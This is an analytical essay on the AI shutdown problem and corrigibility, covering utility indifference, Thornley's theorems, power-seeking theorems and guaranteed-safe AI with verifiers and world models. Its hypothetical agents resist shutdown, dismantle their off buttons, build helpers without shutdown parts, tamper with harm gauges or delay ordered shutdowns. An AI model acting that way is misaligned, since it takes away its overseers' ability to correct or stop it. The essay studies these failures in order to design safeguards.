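The calculation assumed that the robot's uncertainty was accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which case holds and advises the robot. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

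The faulty robot always takes the risky action. If the human advises the safe one, the robot treats her advice as a mistake, because on its understanding of her goals the risky action is better in both cases. In 5% of games the sign error coincides with the dangerous case and she loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She never gains more than 2 in any game, so she loses on average whatever advice she gives. The faulty robot also ignores a shutdown command, because it expects up to 54 from carrying on and nothing from stopping.

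Carey argues that for uncertainty to make the robot defer, it would have to cover everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would use shortcuts, which would have to be free of bugs. People want an off switch for when the other safeguards have failed, and a robot that defers only if its beliefs are right may not defer then.

Carey then considers a robot built to shut down when told. The human can now advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This protection depends on one small module, which programmers might be able to verify, rather than on all the robot's beliefs. But if the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works, she again loses on average.

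*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The first is that it might not value new information. The comparison with free information works for agents that maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. But some theories of choice let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such an agent can sometimes prefer to decide without the free information. A proof that an AI will defer therefore needs assumptions about how it makes decisions as well as about its goals.

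Neth's other reason is that a value-learning agent might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result about assistants that infer a person's goal from what she does. If her action is a best choice under two goals, the assistant can't become certain which one she has, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose an assistant thinks it 60% likely that she wants tea and 40% likely that she wants coffee. If filling the kettle is the only sensible first step for both, seeing her fill it leaves the probabilities unchanged. If someone who wanted coffee would be equally likely to start by grinding beans, seeing her fill the kettle raises the probability of tea to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, where it stays until she does something else.

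Carey's objection is the most damaging of the three to the off-switch game as a guarantee. An agent that values learning and has accurate beliefs still defers if the human is reliable enough, even though it never becomes certain of her goals. But if the agent assigns the truth a probability of zero, no observation can raise that probability.

### Utility indifference

A different approach is to change the agent's utility function so that it doesn't mind being off. Nate Soares and three colleagues studied this in 2015 and gave the field the term "corrigible". According to the definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes from them, a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. They set out several requirements, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible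 Agents*, restates as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

A large reward for shutting down satisfies the first requirement but violates the third, since an agent that can press its own button will do so and do no work. Stuart Armstrong's 2010 proposal, utility indifference, sets the reward for shutting down to exactly the utility the agent expected from continuing. An agent that expected 10 from its work gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so even if it can reach the button, it has no reason to press it or to stop others from pressing it.

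Before that point, the agent may have a reason to avoid the button. Suppose it can dismantle the button and use the components for something worth 0.01. It gets 10 if it leaves the button in place and 10.01 if it dismantles it, so it dismantles the button. If dismantling instead loses the agent 0.01, it leaves the button alone. Carey calls this brittle, because a tiny gain or loss decides whether the agent stays under control. Dismantling the button breaks the second requirement. Carey points out that the same calculation applies to an agent that removes the parts of itself that carry out shutdown, or builds a helper without them, so the fourth requirement fails too.

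A designer could raise the credit to 10.01, matching the best the agent could get by any route. The agent would then be indifferent, and its utility function would no longer determine what it does. The designer could add a rule that the agent defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, but Carey argues that it would then defer on every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly summarise the 2015 results, saying that Soares and his colleagues could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

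Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, is more optimistic. He constructs a safety layer for utility maximisers of any capability and proves that it keeps them correctable in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where the agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman accepts that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, so anyone relying on the theorem has to show that the agent's real environment is not hostile.

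### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether these failures come from particular designs or have a more general cause. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when this means giving up something they value.

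Conditions that seem harmless can have this effect. Suppose a coffee-making robot can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never run in a circle, which are two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that it is indifferent between making 10 cups before someone presses the button and making 15 cups with no press. It prefers 16 cups to 15, so it must also prefer 16 cups with no press to 10 cups with a press. By the same reasoning, it prefers 10 cups with a press to 14 cups without one. It is therefore indifferent only if it would make exactly 15 cups without a press, and at any other number it has a reason to prevent the press or bring it about. Utility indifference is meant to keep the agent at that one number all the time, which is why a difference of a hundredth of a unit can disrupt it.

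Whether the robot acts on its preference depends on how much it would have to give up to interfere with the button. Thornley finds that a more patient agent will give up more to influence the button. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit a day while it runs, and values each day's earnings at a fraction γ of the previous day's. The future is worth γ/(1 − γ) to it, which is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. A robot with the higher γ would therefore give up eleven times as much to keep running. Developers have a reason to build patient agents, because they want AI systems that can carry out long projects.

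The argument does not prove that a safe design is impossible. An agent could avoid its conclusion by having no preference between outcomes with and without a press, even when someone adds a cup to one side. Such an agent does not meet the condition that it can compare any two outcomes, so a designer would have to explain how it could still make sensible choices. Thornley presents his theorems as a guide to where solutions might lie.

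### Nayebi's claim of provable corrigibility

Nayebi claims to have found "the first implementable framework for corrigibility, with provable guarantees". His agent receives five separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights decreasing from α₁ to α₅.

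In the proof for a single round, the deference score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting scores 2 × 7 = 14 points lower on deference than one that waits. It could gain at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, for a total of 13. It therefore waits, and similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids harmful side effects. The switch score doesn't affect the comparison because Nayebi defines every state that follows an order to stop as a shutdown state, so in this model the switch always works and the agent always scores 0 for it. Whether a real switch always works is a question of model adequacy.

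In the off-switch game, the robot deferred because its goal was to serve the human, who knew something it didn't. Nayebi's agent defers because its designer rewards it for deferring, which makes the result much more robust. Nayebi notes that in the partially observable game, giving the human more information can make a robot less willing to defer, a problem his agent does not have. The sign error that Carey considered in the task score wouldn't matter either, because the task has the smallest weight. However, the agent waits for approval before every action, and Carey rejected a version of utility indifference partly because it led to an agent like that.

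Deference alone doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee both corrigibility and benefit, he adds two premises from *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt. Vigilance means that the human always switches the agent off when the action is worse than shutdown, given what she knows. Caution means that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. *Human Control* warns that an agent can obey every order from a vigilant human and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable to her, and that its conditions don't rule out other kinds of manipulation.

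A real agent would learn its scores from data, so Nayebi also allows for error. In a single round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a harmful side effect is at most a constant times the combined error in learning and planning. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the learned total gives a bound of about 9%, even if the agent plans perfectly. The learned total must be that accurate for every possible history of the round, but training usually measures average error on the histories in the data. Nayebi says that the remaining problem is ordinary machine learning, a matter of data coverage and generalisation, but a capable agent might do something new in the histories that the data doesn't cover.

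The theorem for many rounds covers only agents that hardly plan ahead, because it also requires every safety margin to be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). Here *M* is the largest possible total score in a round, and γ measures how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. The margin for side effects is less than α₄, while *M* is more than 4α₄, because three of the other weights are larger than α₄. The condition therefore implies that α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be less than 1/9 whatever the weights are.

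With γ that small, the bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each round. After ten rounds it multiplies the error by more than 387 million, so it is informative only if the error is minute. The accompanying guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds requires zero error and the highest possible task value in every safe round. These limits come from how the theorem bounds what happens in later rounds, and a better proof might avoid them.

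Nayebi's framework also relies on what the agent can't do. His first theorem covers agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. If such an agent can shut down, can reach catastrophic states that give positive rewards, and can rewrite its future rewards to a value higher than any genuine one, it can't meet all five requirements in every environment. Nayebi's own agent adds its five scores into one number and maximises the sum over time. The impossibility result doesn't apply to it because its scores stay within fixed limits and its model includes no action that replaces them with something larger. His positive result therefore doesn't cover an agent that could edit its own scores.

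### Deriving danger

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to prove, by counting outcomes, that a typical agent would resist shutdown.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where there is one final outcome, or right, where it can choose between two. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best outcome lies to the right with probability 2/3. With nine outcomes on the right, the probability is 9/10. If the outcome on the left is shutdown, the agent can't reach any other outcome after choosing it. It can reach many different outcomes by staying on, so staying on is the best plan for most sets of rewards.

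To avoid relying on randomly drawn rewards, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes. If the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, there are six assignments, and in four of them the 5 is on the right. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if, within every such family of assignments, it is optimal at least as often as the alternative. They prove that going right is optimal for most reward functions whenever each outcome on the left can be matched with a similar one on the right and the two sides don't overlap. If the right also has an extra outcome that is best for some reward function, going right is optimal strictly more often than going left in some families.

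"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a given state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well it could do from there, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that leads to a single outcome has a power of 1/2, one that offers a choice of two has 2/3, and one that offers three has 3/4. One action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power on average.

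Turner and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the best plan does not always seek power. One path leads to a place where the agent can choose among three outcomes, and a shorter path leads to only two of them. The longer path offers more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only when the third outcome is the best, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the shorter path reaches the best outcome sooner.

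The shutdown result assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next moment compares the first state on the left with the first state on the right, and with independent rewards each is equally likely to be better. Here too, a more patient agent is more likely to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one final state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

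### What the counting leaves out

Two philosophers have questioned how much such results show. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, argues that the leading theorems do not establish that AI agents are likely to seek power in a dangerous way. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, analysed an agent with randomly selected desires. He found some biases, including one towards choices that leave more options open later, but concluded that they give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

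The weakest step is from "most reward functions" to the ones developers will actually use. Developers don't assign rewards at random. If they chose rewards carefully enough that shutdown was the best outcome in 95% of the cases where someone wanted it, the agent would resist in only 5% of those cases, even if nine other outcomes were available. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every assignment equally is a choice, that some assignments are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how well developers can specify goals, and the theorem does not prove it.

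The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the model distinguishes ten ways the world might look after shutdown and gives each its own reward. There are now ten outcomes on the left and nine on the right, so the best one is on the right with probability 9/19, slightly less than half. A defender could answer that a running agent can usually influence the world in more ways than one that is off, so a finer description should add more outcomes on the right than on the left. This is plausible for a capable agent, but it is again a premise about the world.

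Seeking power in this technical sense does not necessarily hurt anyone. Someone who saves money or learns a language gains options and may take none from other people. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Optimal agents and trained ones

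The off-switch game and the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that make the best possible choice. In the game, a nearly optimal agent will still defer to the human nearly always, as long as deferring is clearly better. In the original example, bypassing a human who makes no mistakes lowers expected utility by 4, so an agent whose expected utility is within 1 of the best can bypass her at most a quarter of the time. If the agent is 99% sure of its action, bypassing her lowers expected utility by only 0.1, and an agent within 0.1 of the best could bypass her every time. The theorem therefore gives less protection as the agent becomes more confident, unless its planning also improves.

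The conclusion about power can reverse for an agent that doesn't know all its options. Turner and colleagues describe a fork with two final outcomes on the left and three on the right. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If rewards are independent, the best outcome is on the right with probability 3/5. But a learning agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find those two outcomes, and the best of the three it knows is on the right with probability only 1/3, so it will usually go left.

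*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting argument beyond optimal agents. It covers any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, and many others that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent chooses between ten outcomes, nine of them on the right, using a rule based only on their utilities. Averaged over all the ways of assigning the utilities, the agent chooses each outcome equally often, so it goes right 90% of the time. This is true even of an agent that always picks the worst outcome. The tendency therefore doesn't require intelligence, although the agent does have to be able to reach the outcomes it picks.

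That replaces the premise of optimality with another. For a trained network, changing the parameter would mean changing the rewards used in training, and the argument holds only if the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function that developers trained them on. Experiments would have to establish how far they optimise it.

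Some evidence comes from trained agents in simple settings. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses what one would have to assume to prove that an AI with the goal of shutting down is safe. It cites a study in which game-playing agents trained to be curious learned to avoid dying, even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar to interest them. This fits the theory's prediction that agents with many different goals will want to survive, but these agents had no human operator to resist. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) comes closer to the off-switch game. It derives a threshold related to the incentive to disable a switch, for neural networks that learn in a small, finite world, but deliberately excludes the switch from what the networks learn to value.

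These results leave open what a large trained model would do about its own shutdown. Conitzer points out that the goal in a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output. For example, a model trained to complete every task might delay a shutdown it was told to carry out quickly. He also warns that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but does so only in the range of situations that people have evaluated.

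## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Theorems about an agent's goals are hard to apply to a trained system, because nobody can be sure what goals training gave it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on knowing those goals. A verifier has to approve each output before it takes effect, so the AI can be a network that nobody understands. The spending gate works the same way, but it only has to add up payments. A verifier that judges whether an action will hurt anyone needs a model of the world in which the AI acts. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system with this kind of check "guaranteed safe".

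### The three components

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The town that uses the water wants the reservoir as full as possible, and the harm to avoid is water spilling over the top. The proposal has three components:

- The world model takes the present state of the world (the water level and the weather) and an action (how far the AI opens the gates). It returns a probability for each state that may follow and for each reading the AI's instruments may show.
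- The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the dam, this could be the probability of a spill in the next 24 hours.
- The verifier takes the same policy and model and calculates or estimates that number. It may return a range, such as 0 to 0.03.

If π is the policy, *m* the world model and *V*(π, *m*) the verifier's output, the system counts as guaranteed safe when *V*(π, *m*) lies within a permissible set. For the dam, that set might be all values up to 0.05. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose such limits by collective deliberation. They keep the specification's value within fixed bounds so that an AI can satisfy it completely. Once an AI has reduced the chance of a spill to 0, it has nothing further to gain, whereas it could always try to raise an unbounded safety score.

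Each component can be more or less rigorous. The table gives the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish, ranked by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Levels with the same number in different columns don't correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
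| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some terms to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
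| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
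| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a very rigorous model of the dam's sensors and a looser one of the people living nearby.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of a spill when the verifier can supply neither a proof nor a sound bound. The estimate must approach the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. This is much weaker in practice, because the estimate may still be badly wrong when somebody has to decide whether to open the gates.

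All of these guarantees hold only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for mistakes in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the AI adjusts the gates once an hour and ε is 0.0001, the guarantee is about 90% after 1,000 hours (six weeks) and 37% after 10,000 hours (about fourteen months). The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, because the proof does not supply it.

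One way to limit this decay is to approve the AI for only a short period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a backup controller. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor has to catch errors before they do harm, because renewing the approval every day doesn't by itself stop the daily risks from adding up.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

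Some things the dam's operators don't know have no agreed probability. Forecasters may say only that the chance of a storm tomorrow is between 1% and 4%. A farmer upstream may empty her pond into the river, and nobody has any basis for estimating how likely that is. This is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

In the formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model may return a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one. For people and other very complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI.

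Suppose the reservoir is full. If the farmer keeps her pond, the reservoir spills only in a storm, so the probability of a spill is between 1% and 4%. If she empties it, the probability is between 20% and 30%. The verifier has to use 30%, which is over the town's limit of 5%, so it rejects the plan. Now suppose the AI first lowers the water by a metre, so that the reservoir spills only if the farmer empties her pond and there is a storm. The probability is then at most 4%, so the verifier approves the plan.

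The town gets this guarantee without guessing what the farmer will do, but it wastes water whenever she does nothing. The set of behaviours also has to be limited, because no policy will pass if the model allows for somebody blowing up the dam.

### Three theories about a wall

Even when every theory gives definite probabilities, people may not know which one is right. Suppose the AI plans to raise the water level, and the harm is now that the dam wall fails. Engineers have three theories about the wall. The posterior probability in the table is the probability the engineers give each theory after considering the evidence.

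| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the wall fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The wall is worn | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The wall is cracked | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average chance of failure, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0077, the sum of the last column. The worst case is 0.5. A town that accepts a risk of up to 1% would raise the water if it used the average, but not if it used the worst case.

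Neither figure is satisfactory. Almost two thirds of the average comes from the cracked-wall theory, which the engineers think very unlikely. If they gave that theory a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, and a sound wall 0.89, the average would be 0.0127 and the plan would fail the test. The decision therefore depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. Using the worst case avoids that problem because it ignores the probabilities, but then any far-fetched theory can be enough to rule out any action.

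*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves two versions of an intermediate bound, which uses the most alarming theory among those that are still plausible.

The simpler version covers independent observations from a source that never changes. One multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory. The bound is the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product. For the dam, this is the cracked-wall theory, so the bound is 0.5. If further inspections lowered that theory's posterior to 0.003, its product would fall to 0.0015. The worn-wall theory would then have the largest product, and the bound would be 0.02.

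With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it gives a higher chance of harm, so the bound is at least as high as the true risk. However, the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It also assumes that observations are independent, but those of an AI that operates a dam aren't, because the AI affects what it observes. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.

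### A bound for changing conditions

The version for changing conditions ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number someone must choose in advance. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps.

A sound wall is always on the list. A worn wall stays on the list if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and a cracked wall stays if α is at most 0.01. The bound is therefore 0.5 for α up to 0.01, 0.02 for α between 0.01 and 0.091, and 0.001 for larger α.

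Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every moment and for every action. Suppose each of the three theories had a probability of 1/3 before any data came in. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.0167. The engineers can choose 0.016, which removes the cracked-wall theory and gives a bound of 0.02. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps the cracked-wall theory and gives a bound of 0.5. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore loosens the bound from 2% to 50% on the same evidence.

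The proof uses the fact that data rarely count heavily against the theory that produced them. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. In the example, the posterior of a crack has fallen from 1/3 to 0.01, which is 3% of its initial value. If the wall is cracked, evidence this misleading occurs at most 3% of the time. The confidence level describes how often such evidence occurs, not the probability that this wall is safe.

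The most important premise is that the true theory has a prior above zero. Suppose the real danger is that the ground under the dam is slipping, and nobody has included a theory about the ground. The calculation still produces 0.02, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything. With independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories that best predict the data, and a theory can predict a century of water levels accurately and still be wrong about when the dam will fail.

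Choosing α requires knowing roughly how large the prior is, not just that it is above zero. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00000005. With an α this small, theories that the evidence has almost ruled out stay on the list, and one alarming theory among them is enough to block an action. A richer set of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it makes the guarantee more conservative.

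Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with random rewards. The average rewards depend on which of 1,024 possible patterns is the hidden one. Any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as averaging over the theories. In this game, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a guardrail with that guarantee is among the very cautious ones.

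With a large α, the guardrail in this experiment overestimated the risk more often overall than the theorem guaranteed, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%. Even if the risk of each action is limited, the risk over a whole game can be high. If every action has a 10% chance of ending the game, the chance that the game ends within 25 actions is about 93%.

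Another difficulty is how the AI learns that harm has occurred. Suppose one theory predicts when the wall fails and another predicts when the gauge records a failure. While the gauge works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. If α is small enough, both will probably stay on the list. If the theory about real failures also classes tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

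Bengio and colleagues list further open problems. Exact posteriors take too much computation for realistic theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. A full theory of the world may also be too large to use, so the bounds would have to work with partial explanations.

Later work keeps the basic idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would maintain a posterior over explanatory theories, favour simpler ones that fit the data, and use them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set amount or more. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that raised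 the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds, but allow one that raised the chance from 20% to 30%, a rise of about 0.54. The threshold therefore limits the relative increase in the odds of harm, and a dangerous situation can remain dangerous. People also set a limit on the total risk added over a whole run, because small risks can add up.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

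Critics object that scientists can't build anything close to the world models these proposals need. Proofs start from complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack for the situations that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that checks DNA sequences before a machine makes them, and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Critics reply that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

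Dalrymple, Omohundro and colleagues argue that current physical theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They therefore think the laws of physics are not the main obstacle, but they admit that producing and verifying models based on these laws would take immense computation.

A more practical reply is to prove something narrower. Drawing on work by Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted area or for a limited time. A synthesizer that blocks a fixed list of sequences only has to compare each request with the list, so nobody needs to simulate a human body. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones,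 which a capable AI might help someone design.

Critics also object that even a model with perfect rules needs data on the state of the world at the start. In 2024 researchers finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

The verifier doesn't always need complete data. If the gauge at the dam is accurate to within 10 centimetres, the verifier can check the plan for every water level in that range. This works because a small error in the level stays small. In a system where small differences grow quickly, the range soon includes almost every possible outcome, and the verifier can't approve anything useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. That prevents false confidence, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use.

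They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a verifier has to catch every harmful plan the AI might propose, including those nobody has thought of, while an AI that wants to cause harm only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and can correct mistakes as it goes.

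A broader criticism is that the method replaces the question of whether the AI is safe with the question of whether the world model is right, which may be equally hard to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge a particular assumption, for example that the farmer's pond holds no more than a certain amount of water.

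Modeling the world can also be easier than understanding the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Someone who can't understand how the policy chooses its moves can still check that each one is legal. Similarly, engineers may understand how water behaves in a reservoir even if they don't understand the AI that controls the gates, and they can use the same model of the reservoir to check the AI's successor.

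How much this helps depends on the kind of model. Experts can dispute the assumptions in a model they have fully audited (level 3), but the assumptions in a black-box simulator (level 1) are as hard to inspect as the AI's own. The proof still cannot establish four conditions, including that the model fits the deployed system.

The objections about physical machines concern inspection as well as prediction. Someone who buys a DNA machine with a safety proof can check the proof, but can't easily tell whether the machine has the wiring that the proof describes. Omohundro and Tegmark propose building machines from simple verified parts, including sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. This would make substitution harder, but the buyer still has to trust the factory or inspect the parts.

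### A contract for a camera

In narrow domains, engineers can sometimes avoid modelling the most complicated part of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when nobody can write down what it means to recognise a pedestrian. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues have applied a similar idea to vehicles that steer by camera. They use "perception contracts", which limit the vision system's error in estimating quantities such as the vehicle's position.

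An invented example shows how such a contract works. A car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step its vision network estimates how far it is from the centre, and the controller moves it back by half of that estimate. Wind can push it by up to 0.2 metres. If the true distance is *x*, the error in the estimate is *e* and the push from the wind is *w*, the new distance is

*x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) + *w* = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e* + *w*.

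If the car is within 1 metre of the centre and the error is at most 0.6 metres, the new distance is at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 metre, so the car is still in its lane. By induction, it stays there for as long as the error stays within 0.6 metres, and this limit on the error is the contract.

The proof needs no model of how light, weather and road paint produce an image. Engineers can test the contract by driving the car, measuring its true position and comparing it with the network's estimate. If they find that the contract holds in daylight but fails when the sun is low, they can restrict the car to the conditions where it holds. The tests can't show that the network will meet the contract on every image, so the result combines a proof about the controller with test evidence about the camera.

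This contract works because safety depends on one measurable quantity and errors have their effects within seconds. A similar contract for an AI that gives medical or political advice would have to limit the AI's errors in predicting what people will do with the advice, and nobody can measure those errors on a test track.

### What ARIA has built and changed

The largest test of the wider proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*, with three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The programme would build a "gatekeeper" AI that checks what other AI systems do, and demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only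 through such gatekeepers.

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme needed, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

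ARIA then cancelled the next round of grants for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Projects from the first round could run to their planned end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and ARIA announced Nora Ammann as the new programme director. She had helped run the programme from the start.

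The revised plan dates from May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million has gone to the tools, which are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. One is a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. It can express both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Another is a database in which agents can store a theorem only after a checker has accepted its proof.

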